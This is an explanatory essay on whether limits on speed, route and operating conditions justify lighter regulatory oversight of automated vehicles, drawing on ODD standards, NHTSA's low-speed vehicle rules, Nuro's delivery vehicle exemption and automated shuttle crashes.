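# Do limits on where and how AI agents operate justify lighter oversight?

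## What deployment restrictions are and how rules use them

A deployment-domain restriction is a limit on where, when, how fast or for what purpose an automated system may operate. Examples include a shuttle that keeps to one loop of road and a robotaxi that serves only part of a city, inside a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that its software keeps it from crossing. Engineers set these limits because their systems cannot handle every situation. Governments also use them to decide how closely to watch a system. Many rules impose fewer requirements on a machine that stays within limits an official can observe. These include US rules for low-speed vehicles, which have a top speed of 25 mph, and drone rules that depend on where the aircraft flies. Some proposals would treat AI agents similarly, with limits on their tools, access and purpose.

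Lighter oversight in exchange for limits on deployment makes sense only if staying within those limits means low risk. Road vehicles are the best place to start because their engineers have developed a fairly precise vocabulary for such limits.

### The operational design domain

In automated driving, the full set of limits is called the operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A concept paper from ASAM, which writes data standards for the car industry, reproduces SAE's definition of an ODD as the conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. SAE's document J3016 also grades driving automation by level. At Level 2, a human must supervise at all times. At Level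 3, the system drives but may prompt a human to take over. At Level 4, it drives itself within its ODD and needs no human fallback, and at Level 5 it has no ODD limits.

The International Organization for Standardization has a standard for writing such descriptions, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). It sorts the conditions into scenery (fixed features such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle's own motion).

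A real description of deployment restrictions can be very short. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposed rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, quotes California's terms for admitting Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz. Drive Pilot works only on highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 mph. The permit rules out city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system. A police officer could check most of these restrictions from the roadside, but applying the last one requires knowing how well Drive Pilot performs in a given kind of weather.

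Small differences in the wording of a restriction can change whether a vehicle is within its operational design domain (ODD). Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and offers a formal version in which every line of an ODD is a statement that is true or false at a given time and place. His sample has three lines: motorways only, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. In the formal version, the line about pedestrians becomes a variable that is true whenever a pedestrian is on the road. If a stranded driver walks along the hard shoulder, pedestrians are still prohibited there, but the vehicle is outside its formal ODD.

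In a draft of the standard, ISO (2022) required a developer who names a broad condition to accept everything under it, so an ODD that includes rain also includes downpours. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, its ODD must state that limit. Conditions can also depend on each other. In the draft's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry and up to 40 km/h in rain.

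ISO and ASAM both state that in practice no ODD definition covers everything a vehicle may meet. ISO concludes that the system needs fallback manoeuvres for when it is outside its ODD. An ODD therefore specifies the conditions the designers had in mind, but doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will meet only those conditions on the street.

### Why regulators like limits they can see

Tiered regulation sorts systems into classes and requires less testing, approval or reporting for the lower ones. Because risk is hard to measure in advance, rules often sort systems by a risk proxy, which is an easily observed property, such as top speed, used in place of risk itself.

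Deployment restrictions are appealing because they are practical to enforce. An inspector can check a speed with a radar gun and a route with a map, and neither check requires a company to disclose its code, training data or test logs. In court, both sides can verify that a vehicle was going 31 mph in a 25 mph class, but they would need experts to argue over whether its perception software was good enough.

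US law also makes easily measured limits, such as a maximum speed, look attractive. Federal vehicle safety standards must be "stated in objective terms", and nobody has yet written a general one for automated driving. NHTSA conceded in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for such standards did not exist, and that available tests "cannot conclusively determine" whether an automated driving system is safe. The agency began work on performance requirements only in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

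The main alternative is to review the developer's evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Governments adopted a global UN regulation on automated driving in June 2026, and the draft included a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and monitoring after launch. Reviewing such evidence assesses the risk more directly, but it takes skilled reviewers, a lot of time and access to material that companies guard.

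In 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme meant to match that kind of review to the operation. It had two levels. Step 1 was generally for vehicles with fallback personnel, trained people who watch the system continuously and intervene before a hazard develops. Step 2 was for vehicles without them. The requirements differed because fallback personnel can make up for the software's deficiencies. Applicants at either level would have needed an independent assessment of their safety case and would have had to report periodically and after certain events. NHTSA wrote that admission would still not amount to an assurance of safety.

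The programme never started because NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, after reading the comments. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that NHTSA did so mainly because it expected "sparse participation". A carmakers' association had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had asked NHTSA to make the programme mandatory.

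The low interest is not very surprising, because most automated driving in the United States needs no advance approval from NHTSA (Federal Register, 2025). A manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the ordinary federal standards, adds the driving system and may then drive it, subject to state law. A company that stayed out of AV STEP would have lost little. Developers will accept limits or scrutiny in return for lighter treatment only if the ordinary treatment is burdensome.

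Limits on operation do constrain companies when a vehicle needs an exemption because it fails the ordinary standards, for instance by having no mirrors. Under its exemption programme for research and demonstration vehicles, NHTSA often approves a single fixed route after reviewing it turn by turn, and companies often have to request an amendment just to add a turn or a stop. From 2016 through 2025, the programme covered a little over 460 imported vehicles in more than 360 projects, an average of between one and two vehicles per project. According to the Federal Register text, this close supervision becomes inefficient for larger operations.

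NHTSA has therefore changed its method for vehicles in commercial service. Since June 2025 it has planned to attach "operational authorizations" to exemptions. The first authorization fits what the system can do at the time, and the agency can widen it later without reopening the whole exemption. NHTSA expects a small, low-speed, local deployment to grow to include entirely different capabilities. This seems a reasonable way to handle a changing technology, and it lets the agency tighten terms quickly if problems appear. But it also means the original limit is meant to be temporary, and a good record at low speed in one neighbourhood is weaker evidence of how the same vehicle will perform at higher speed across a city.

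### Three ways a limit can lower risk

Dividing risk into its parts helps show what a limit does. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It splits the probability into how often hazardous behaviour arises, how long the system operates where that behaviour could hurt someone, and how likely it is that somebody or something can still bring the event under control. In the paper's example, a vehicle's failure to brake properly becomes dangerous only when a pedestrian is nearby.

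One way to lower risk is to expose fewer people. A delivery robot that runs at 4 a.m., or a truck on a closed industrial site, can make the same mistakes as any other but is less likely to hit someone because few people are nearby.

A limit can also reduce the variety of situations the system must handle. A motorway has no oncoming traffic and few pedestrians, so a system confined to motorways needs fewer skills, and its developers can test a larger share of the situations it will meet. This is the main engineering purpose of an ODD. Hazardous behaviour should become rarer, provided the excluded situations are the ones the system handles badly.

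Finally, a limit can reduce the harm from each failure, most directly by capping speed. A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it has a quarter as much at 20 mph as at 40. Low speed also gives everyone more time to react, which makes them more likely to bring the failure under control.

A single limit rarely reduces every part of the risk, and reducing one part can increase another. Running a vehicle only at night exposes fewer people but makes it harder for the cameras to detect those who are there. A fixed route narrows the range of situations the vehicle encounters but may take it past a school gate twice an hour. These limits also don't improve the software. A regulator who gives credit for a limit should be able to name the part of the risk it reduces.

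### Whether the limit holds

Some limits are only stated in a manual, contract or permit, while others are enforced, meaning the system itself prevents anyone from crossing them. The published terms for Drive Pilot seem to contain both. The system "can only operate" on highways in daylight at up to 40 mph, which reads like an enforced limit. The permit also "excludes" construction zones and heavy rain, but those exclusions are only stated unless the car can detect such conditions and will not operate in them.

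In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, Hawkins sets out what a developer must show before a limit can support a claim of safety. The vehicle must operate safely inside the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimal-risk condition such as a controlled stop. If the evidence for safety inside the conditions falls short, Hawkins recommends restricting the vehicle further.

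Some limits are easy for a vehicle to detect and others are hard, depending largely on whether the condition is fixed or changing. A street map is fixed, at least from one day to the next, so a vehicle that can locate itself can compare its position with a geofence. A speed governor needs no information about the outside world at all. Weather, road closures and crowds, however, change while the vehicle is driving. Some features stay in place but change state. The ISO draft gives the examples of a bridge that opens for ships and a road whose traffic reverses direction at certain hours. The draft also allows a developer to define a boundary as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Unless the vehicle can forecast the rain, it can detect that it has crossed that boundary only after driving through two minutes of it.

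For this reason, domain exit has to mean any operation outside the permitted conditions, whether the system moved or the conditions changed around it. According to ASAM, a vehicle has left its ODD once the real world no longer matches the one it was designed for, which can happen even if the vehicle hasn't moved. NHTSA listed bad weather, overgrown foliage and road construction among the routine things that could exceed the abilities of even the most advanced systems in early 2025. The vehicle can change as well. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Colwell and colleagues in which the permitted domain shrinks during operation when monitors find that part of the vehicle has degraded. A car with a dirty sensor would then no longer be allowed to drive in the dark.

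Official documents leave much of this to the developer. ISO 34503 gives a format for describing the operating conditions but explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring them, and the 2022 draft let the manufacturer decide where to set the boundary. If a rule grants lighter oversight to any system that stays within its ODD, the company that benefits from the rule also sets the boundary that qualifies it.

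### The arithmetic of leaving the domain

A little algebra shows how much a leaky limit costs. Let *r* be the risk per mile inside the domain, *e* the share of miles outside it, and *k* the number of times riskier those outside miles are. Total risk per mile is then

$$R = (1-e)\,r + e\,k\,r$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of miles are driven outside the domain and that each is 50 times as risky as a mile inside it. The overall risk per mile is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 times the in-domain figure, almost double what a study of in-domain driving would suggest. Slightly more than half of the expected harm comes from the miles outside the domain.

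| Share of driving outside the domain (*e*) | Total risk if outside miles are 5 times as risky | Total risk if they are 50 times as risky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 2% | 1.08 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 5.90 |

(All figures are multiples of the in-domain risk.)

Enforcement reduces *e*, the share of miles driven outside the domain. A good fallback reduces *k*, the relative risk of those miles, since a car that detects a downpour and pulls over is much safer than one that continues at full speed. Either is enough if it works well enough. With *k* at 50, though, keeping total risk within 10% of the in-domain figure requires limiting driving outside the domain to about one mile in 490. If the restriction had halved the vehicle's risk, driving 2% of miles outside the domain at *k* = 50 would cancel nearly all of that reduction.

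Outsiders seldom know either number. NHTSA observed in 2025 that little public information existed even on how many automated vehicles were on US roads and where they were operating, let alone on how often they ran outside the conditions they were designed for.

The formula also gives risk per mile, but total harm to the public depends on how many miles are driven. At one injury per million miles, 50 vehicles driving 40,000 miles a year each would cause about two injuries annually. A fleet of 25,000 with the same safety record and the same mileage per vehicle would cause about 1,000. A rule that places vehicles in a light tier because of their speed or route, regardless of fleet size, treats the two fleets alike. Reading a total as a rate is also a mistake. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, but judging whether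 the systems were safer or more dangerous than human drivers requires knowing how many miles they drove.

The case for lighter oversight depends on three questions about each limit. The first is whether it predicts risk or merely correlates with a deployment being small and new. The second is whether it holds when there is rain, roadworks or an impatient user. The third is whether it still works when a company can earn more by stretching it, or avoid needing approval by designing a product to fall just below it. Regulators have tried such limits on enough vehicles and drones to provide some evidence on each question.

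## Speed caps: the low-speed vehicle class

Since 1998 the United States has used top speed to decide how many safety standards a small car must meet. Federal law defines a low-speed vehicle as one with four wheels and a top speed above 20 mph but no higher than 25. NHTSA created the class for golf cars and similar vehicles, and it now also includes small electric trucks and driverless delivery vehicles.

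### A rule for golf cars

Before 1998, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1998), a vehicle that looked unlike a car and could not exceed 20 mph was not legally a motor vehicle, so only states and towns regulated it. Anything faster counted as a passenger car and had to meet the full set of federal standards, including crash tests. Meanwhile, residents of retirement communities in Arizona, California and Florida were driving golf cars to the shops, and dealers were modifying some of them to go faster. In 1996 the manufacturer Bombardier, which wanted to sell a two-seat electric car in such places, asked NHTSA to raise the threshold to 25 mph. That would have taken its car out of federal regulation altogether.

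NHTSA instead put vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 mph in a separate class, under a short rule called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 500, or FMVSS 500. They must have headlamps, tail lamps, stop lamps, turn signals, reflectors, mirrors, a windshield, a parking brake, seat belts and an identification number. The standard sets no performance requirements for most of these parts, and in 1998 it included no test of the brakes that stop the vehicle. Low-speed vehicles don't need air bags or crash tests, and NHTSA later confirmed in a letter that most of the standards that protect a car's occupants don't apply to them.

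NHTSA gave two reasons for not holding these vehicles to the full standards. Meeting them would have added so much structure, weight and cost that nobody could have sold the vehicles, and it seemed unnecessary given their low speed and "relatively controlled operating environments". Safety would depend on the vehicle's design, the driver's ability and the roads used. But NHTSA regulates only the vehicle, while states license drivers and decide which roads the vehicles may use. The light federal rules therefore relied from the start on limits that the agency could recommend but not impose.

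The evidence that those local limits worked was weak. In Sun City, Arizona, golf cars shared lanes with other traffic on any road with a speed limit up to 35 mph, and four people had died in golf-car crashes since 1995. Palm Desert, California, kept golf cars in their own lanes wherever the limit was above 25 mph, and nobody had died. But about 6,000 golf cars used Sun City's roads and only about 250 used Palm Desert's. At Sun City's death rate, Palm Desert would have had about 0.17 deaths over the same period, so a count of zero is almost no evidence for its rules. NHTSA mentioned the difference in golf-car numbers in 1998, but when it returned to the comparison ten years later, it quoted only its earlier remarks about the driving environment.

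### What 25 mph does in a collision

The physical argument for the cap is much stronger. A vehicle at 25 mph has only 39% of the kinetic energy it would have at 40 mph. Braking distance, like energy, grows with the square of speed. Suppose two identical vehicles, one at 25 mph and one at 40, start braking equally hard at the same point. By the place where the slower one stops, the faster one is still travelling at

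$$\sqrt{40^2 - 25^2} \approx 31 \text{ mph}$$

A pedestrian standing just beyond the point where the slower vehicle stops is unhurt, but the faster vehicle would hit them at 31 mph. The actual difference in impact speed is larger, because the faster vehicle also travels farther before its driver or software reacts.

In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, Tefft (2011) estimated these risks from federal records of 422 crashes in six US cities between 1994 and 1998. He wrote the report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. In each crash, a car, van, pickup or SUV moving forwards hit a pedestrian aged 15 or over. He counted an injury as severe if it scored at least 4 on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale, or if the person died.

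*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives a newer estimate, based on 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022, about three-quarters of them in Michigan. Monfort and Mueller work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. The table gives the impact speed for each level of risk.

| Risk to the pedestrian | Severe injury (Tefft) | Death (Tefft) | Death (Monfort and Mueller) |
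| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16 mph | 23 mph | 31 mph |
| 25% | 23 mph | 32 mph | 37 mph |
| 50% | 31 mph | 42 mph | 42 mph |
| 75% | 39 mph | 50 mph | 48 mph |
| 90% | 46 mph | 58 mph | 53 mph |

Interpolating between Tefft's points gives about a 30% risk of severe injury and a 12% risk of death for an impact at 25 mph. At 40 mph, the risks are about 78% and 45%. So the cap greatly reduces these risks, but an impact at the cap is still very dangerous.

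The two studies agree closely on the risk of death at around 42 mph but disagree at 25 mph, the top speed for the low-speed vehicle class. Monfort and Mueller's published formula gives a risk of only about 3% at that speed, less than a quarter of Tefft's estimate. They had expected a higher risk than Tefft's because American vehicles have become larger and taller. Both samples contained too many severe crashes, so the researchers weighted them to match national figures, and many of the impact speeds are reconstructions. Tefft had no speed for 67 of his 422 cases and filled the gaps statistically. A 2019 meta-analysis, *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, also found signs of publication bias in this literature. Its results still support speed limits of 30 to 40 km/h (about 19 to 25 mph) where there are many pedestrians, a range that has the low-speed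 vehicle class at its upper end.

Speed also stops being a sufficient guide to injury risk somewhere below 25 mph, because the vehicle's shape starts to matter. Monfort and Mueller measured the height of each vehicle's front end and compared the median car in their sample with the median pickup. At 15 mph the risk of serious injury (a score of 3 or more, or death) was 9% for the car and 11% for the pickup. At 35 mph it was 52% and 91%. Their formula gives roughly 26% and 53% at 25 mph, so the vehicle's shape can double the risk at the class's top speed. Jalopnik's *25 MPH May Be Too Fast For City Centers* reports the institute's finding that a 25 mph limit may be too high for crowded centres, given how many Americans drive SUVs and pickups. FMVSS 500 does not require a low front end, although golf cars and small electric cars tend to have one.

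A cap also has less effect on typical crashes than the comparison with 40 mph suggests. These curves relate injury to speed at impact, and drivers of ordinary cars often brake before they hit someone. The average impact speed in Monfort and Mueller's sample was about 27 mph, even though the sample leaned towards severe crashes. A cap helps mainly by ruling out the fastest impacts, including those where nobody brakes.

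Automated vehicles without a speed cap can also keep impact speeds low by braking well. In January 2026, a robotaxi run by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, hit a child in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked to about 6 mph before contact, and the child's injuries were reported as minor. That is consistent with Monfort and Mueller's formula, which gives a risk of serious injury of about 3% at that speed, though this is a single case and neither study covered young children. The low speed depended on the car detecting the child in time, whereas a mechanical speed cap limits the impact even when the software detects nothing.

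### Who remains at risk

A cap slows only the vehicle that has it, which is a problem for the people inside. Take a loaded low-speed vehicle of 3,000 pounds at 25 mph, and a 4,500-pound SUV that meets it head-on at 40 mph. If the two lock together, conservation of momentum gives their speed afterwards, in the SUV's direction:

$$\frac{4{,}500 \times 40 - 3{,}000 \times 25}{7{,}500} = 14 \text{ mph}$$

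The SUV loses 26 mph. The small vehicle goes from 25 mph forwards to 14 mph backwards, a change of 39 mph. NHTSA's fastest frontal test for ordinary cars simulates a 35 mph crash with an identical vehicle. The small vehicle's occupants therefore face a harsher crash than the test simulates, without air bags or a crash-tested structure. Passengers in slow automated shuttles risk the same kind of collision.

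Early crash records are consistent with this. In its national database of fatal crashes, NHTSA found nine deaths of golf-car occupants on public roads between 1993 and February 1998, eight of them in collisions with a car or truck. Data from the Consumer Product Safety Commission added seven more deaths. Most golf cars were slower than the new class, so their driving too fast is unlikely to explain many of these deaths. NHTSA expected crashes to become more serious as faster vehicles joined golf cars on the road, so it insisted on seat belts despite early objections from golf-car manufacturers.

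The risk also depends on age. Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit by a car at 25 mph faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. His averages reflect the ages of pedestrians hit nationwide, but NHTSA designed this class largely for retirement communities. Pedestrians and vehicle occupants there are much frailer than average, so a 25 mph cap protects them less than those averages imply.

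The curves mostly describe the harm from the first impact. Tefft's data excluded people who were already sitting or lying in the road, and crashes in which the vehicle also hit something else. Monfort and Mueller note that tall vehicles tend to throw a pedestrian forwards, into the path of the same vehicle. A vehicle that keeps going after hitting someone can cause severe injuries even at low speed, as a Cruise robotaxi did when it dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023.

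Some owners also modify their vehicles to exceed the cap. Federal law forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair shops from disabling safety features, including the design that keeps a low-speed vehicle at or below 25 mph, but that provision does not list private owners. NHTSA considered requiring a label warning drivers not to go faster, but dropped the idea partly because someone who had bought a modified vehicle was unlikely to obey it. Many states also classify e-bikes by top speed, and e-bike sellers face similar demand for more speed.

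### The 35 mph petitions

Within ten years, companies were asking for a higher cap. Environmental Motors, a Californian dealer in electric vehicles, and the manufacturers Mirox and Porteon asked NHTSA to create a class of "medium speed vehicles" with a top speed of 35 mph. These would have had to meet more standards than low-speed vehicles but far fewer than cars. The petitioners argued that small electric vehicles would save fuel and cut emissions, and that a vehicle limited to 25 mph is unsafe in city traffic because it cannot keep up. One supporter suggested that a legal 35 mph vehicle would give people a better option than illegally modifying a slower one.

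NHTSA (2008) refused to extend the short list of requirements to 35 mph vehicles. It had written the list for vehicles in quiet communities, and a 35 mph vehicle would attract people who wanted to drive in general traffic. A crash at 35 mph also involves about twice as much energy as one at 25 mph. The agency said it was "neither necessary nor appropriate" to accept significantly more deaths and serious injuries to save fuel, especially as other manufacturers were developing efficient cars that met every standard.

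NHTSA supported this with crash figures for the roads such vehicles would use. An average of 6,319 vehicle occupants a year died on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, about 17% of all occupant deaths. The agency estimated that the federal standards saved 1,921 lives on those roads in 2005, including 278 saved by air bags.

These numbers show that ordinary city streets are dangerous enough to justify crash protection, but they are less useful for estimating the harm from the proposed class. The 1,921 lives are the benefit of all the standards together, including seat belts, and Mirox's version would have kept the belts and many other requirements while dropping the air bag mandate. NHTSA also did not estimate how many people would switch from cars, and so lose protection, and how many would switch from motorcycles or low-speed vehicles. The petitioners had not estimated this either.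 NHTSA pointed out that they offered no analysis of why their vehicles could do without any particular standard, and it seems fair to expect one from a company asking for an exemption.

The argument about keeping up with traffic deserves more weight than it received. NHTSA itself said in 1998 that a vehicle able to approach 25 mph could escape dangerous situations better than a slower golf car, for instance when turning left across oncoming traffic. A higher top speed can therefore prevent some collisions while making the rest more severe. NHTSA replied in 2008 that any vehicle fast enough for general traffic should meet the standards for general traffic. That makes sense for a 35 mph vehicle, but it leaves the 25 mph vehicle in the same traffic with less protection.

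Of the twelve states that NHTSA surveyed for the 1998 rule, only Arizona had opened all roads with limits up to 35 mph to low-speed vehicles. The others let local governments designate suitable roads. By 2008 many states allowed the vehicles on every road with a limit up to 35 mph, and some allowed them on 45 mph roads. NHTSA said it still expected such use to be limited, because people would not want to travel below 25 mph in mixed traffic except on very short trips. It cited no data on how far people actually drove. Low speed had justified the light standards only in a quiet environment, and the states had removed much of that condition without changing the vehicle.

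Two states had already passed laws for 35 mph electric vehicles before the refusal. In April 2007, Montana allowed them on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and in May 2007, Washington allowed them on roads with limits up to 35 mph. Supporters of Washington's bill told the state senate that 25 mph was too slow and put people at risk. But states can't excuse manufacturers from federal standards, even for vehicles they allow on their roads. NHTSA noted that these vehicles were still passenger cars, trucks or multipurpose vehicles under federal law, so nobody could lawfully build or sell them with only the equipment the states required.

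The Hawaii Department of Transportation cited the refusal when it "strongly" opposed a state bill in its *Testimony of the Department of Transportation* (2010). A more limited proposal before the Alaska Legislature would allow low-speed vehicles on 45 mph highways, but only in areas that are outside cities and have no road connection to Anchorage or Fairbanks. This is at least an attempt to restore the original bargain, in which the vehicle is slow and meets little fast traffic.

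NHTSA has kept the speed cap at 25 mph but has loosened other limits on the class. The 1998 rule excluded trucks. In 2005 the agency admitted them and set a maximum loaded weight of 2,500 pounds, which it raised to 3,000 in 2006 after two electric vehicle makers asked for a higher limit to allow for batteries. It has refused to let anyone turn a full-speed car into a low-speed vehicle by adding a speed governor, since the class exists for vehicles too small to meet the full standards. In 1998 it also said it would consider much stricter requirements with any higher speed cap. It gave the example of Japan's tiny "kei" cars. Japan had raised their permitted engine size from 360 to 660 cc and had gradually tightened their frontal crash test until it matched the test for ordinary cars.

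### Nuro's driverless delivery vehicle

The next test of the class was the R2, a small, driverless electric vehicle that Nuro designed to deliver groceries and other goods at up to 25 mph. It had Level 4 automation and no seats or manual controls, and a remote operator could take over if necessary. Because FMVSS 500 does not require controls for a human driver, Nuro could already use a driverless vehicle in this class without federal approval, as long as it had the required equipment. An earlier model was making deliveries in Arizona.

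Nuro wanted to remove parts that made sense only for people. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) waived three requirements: mirrors, a windshield made of approved material, and a limit on how long the backup camera's picture stays on after the vehicle leaves reverse. The windshield requirement protects occupants and the camera limit keeps a human driver from being distracted, but Nuro's vehicle carried neither occupants nor a driver. Its software used cameras and other sensors instead of mirrors. The exemption ran for two years, to February 2022, and allowed up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period.

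NHTSA made the required safety finding by comparing an R2 without the three features to an otherwise identical R2 with them. Both would use the same software, so the finding did not depend on whether the software could drive safely. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that many standards assume a human driver. It argued that a mirror requirement assumes somebody will look in the mirror and react, so Nuro should have to show that its software could do the same. NHTSA answered that the law required it to judge only the relative safety of the two versions.

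NHTSA's answer may be legally correct, but it reveals a gap in the safety requirements for low-speed vehicles. In 1998 the agency counted the driver's training and ability among three things that would keep these vehicles safe. The R2 has no driver, and neither FMVSS 500 nor the safety finding required a test of the software that replaces one. However, the R2 also has no occupants, so it avoids the greatest weakness of the class, which is the risk that a faster car will injure the people inside. The remaining danger is mainly to people outside the vehicle, and a low top speed does protect them.

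NHTSA did take speed into account when it decided that the exemption was in the public interest. It called the R2 a "low-risk platform" for testing automated driving because the vehicle was slow, light and unoccupied. Yet it did not treat low risk as a reason to collect little information. The exemption came with a long list of conditions:

- Nuro had to tell NHTSA within 24 hours of any crash in which an R2 was moving or another motor vehicle struck it. Crash data were due within another seven days, and Nuro also had to supply a detailed account of what the sensors detected and what the software did in the preceding 30 seconds.
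- Every 90 days it had to report miles driven, maps of where the vehicles travelled, traffic violations, sudden accelerations, remote takeovers and significant changes to the software or operating conditions.
- If a cybersecurity incident could affect safety, Nuro had to stop the whole fleet and obtain NHTSA's approval before restarting it.
- Nuro had to keep ownership and control of every vehicle for its entire life, and be able to order all of them to stop safely.

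A carmakers' association wanted any reporting to end with the two-year exemption and to cover only the waived features. Nuro also asked for narrower requirements. NHTSA refused because it wanted the data to supervise the R2 and to inform future rules. It extended the reporting to the vehicles' whole working life. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported that this was closer oversight than an exempt vehicle normally receives. If Nuro had fitted the mirrors, the windshield and a compliant camera, it could have run the same software at the same speed without any of these conditions.

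## Fixed routes: automated shuttles

Automated shuttles operate under tighter limits than almost any other vehicle on public roads. They are slow, keep to one short route, and usually carry an attendant. *Low-Speed Automated Vehicles (LSAVs) in Public Transportation* (Coyner, Blackmer and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical shuttle as having four to ten seats and a speed of about 15 mph. Most ran on simple loops in places like office parks and campuses. Shuttles should therefore be the easiest case for the argument that limits on deployment justify lighter oversight.

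### How a shuttle follows its path

Engineers record a shuttle's route in advance, and the shuttle then repeats it. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes this process for a shuttle made by the French company Navya. On the mapping run, the shuttle's sensors recorded kerbs, road markings, signs and buildings. In service, the shuttle estimated its position from satellite signals, wheel speed and motion sensors, and checked its surroundings against the map using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

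The map can also contain driving instructions. For the Olli 2.0, a shuttle from the US firm Local Motors, the map specified the speed on each stretch and where to signal, turn and stop, according to the City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study* (2022). In the Japanese town of Eiheiji, small electric carts instead follow a wire laid in the road.

Most shuttles can do little about an obstacle except stop. Navya programmed its shuttle to halt 3 metres from anything in its path, and the shuttle could not steer around a parked truck. The attendant had to drive it around the obstacle with a hand-held controller, return it to the path and switch the automation back on. Attendants in Denver did the same when construction vehicles blocked the way, according to *LSAV Mini Case Studies*, an appendix to Coyner and colleagues' report. Another appendix, the *Literature Review*,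 describes a winter test in Minnesota in which a shuttle often mistook falling snow and snowbanks for obstacles.

So when an ordinary obstruction blocks the way, the shuttle leaves its approved path and a person takes control. The shuttle routinely leaves its operating domain in this way, even though its route is fixed.

### When stopping causes trouble

The Las Vegas shuttle had a collision on its first day of public service, in November 2017. Its planners had chosen a 0.6-mile loop with only right turns, to reduce conflicts with oncoming traffic. A delivery truck was backing into an alley ahead. The shuttle detected the truck, slowed and had almost stopped about 3 metres away when the attendant pressed an emergency button. The truck kept reversing, and its front tyre hit the shuttle 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped, but nobody was hurt.

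The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the truck driver reversed, expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away to let him finish. It added that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. The controller, which also worked the horn, was in a storage compartment. Keolis, the company operating the shuttle, later told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout each trip.

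Nevada's definition of a minimal-risk condition included a complete stop, and the shuttle had stopped when the truck hit it. A human driver would probably have sounded the horn or backed away.

In February 2020, a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked hard in a residential area and injured one of its two passengers, who slid from her seat to the floor. The shuttle, made by the French company EasyMile, was driving itself at 7.1 mph. *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024), by the city's transport technology programme, Smart Columbus, attributes the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which broke one of the rules that must hold for the shuttle to keep moving. The programme had put its shuttles through 115 tests and exercises beforehand.

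Insurance Journal (2020) reported that, five days later, NHTSA suspended passenger service on all 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states. EasyMile called the shuttle's stop "the safest response" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020). The company adjusted the rules to trigger fewer stops, and its plan for returning to service included seat belts, audio warnings and more operator training. Smart Columbus still told passengers to expect sudden stops.

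Pedestrian injury curves make 7 mph look fairly safe, but they don't cover people inside a vehicle that brakes without warning. A shuttle that brakes at every doubtful signal protects the people in front of it but puts its passengers at some risk, and a lower speed limit only partly removes that conflict.

### When a person overrides the system

Toyota's e-Palette bus, which ran in the Tokyo athletes' village in 2021, had even tighter limits. The village was closed to general traffic, and the bus followed a preset route at up to 19 km/h (12 mph). It was a Level 2 system with an operator on board, who could start, slow or stop the bus in automated mode but could not steer it.

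Japan's committee for investigating automated-vehicle accidents explained the collision in its *Automated Vehicle Accident Investigation Report* (2023). At a crossing, the bus braked if its sensors found anyone on the crosswalk or the nearby pavement, and the operator then had to press "GO". After that, the software stopped checking the pavement and watched only the part of the crosswalk in the bus's lane. In August 2021, a bus turning right at a junction without traffic lights had nearly stopped for the crossing when the operator pressed "GO". As it accelerated, a visually impaired pedestrian turned towards the crosswalk. The operator slowed the bus too late, and the pedestrian walked into its side.

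Toyota (2021) said the automatic brakes and the operator's emergency brake had both come on before contact. The trade site ActuIA reported a contact speed of 1–2 km/h. The committee classed the injuries to the pedestrian, a Paralympic judoka, as minor, but he withdrew from his competition.

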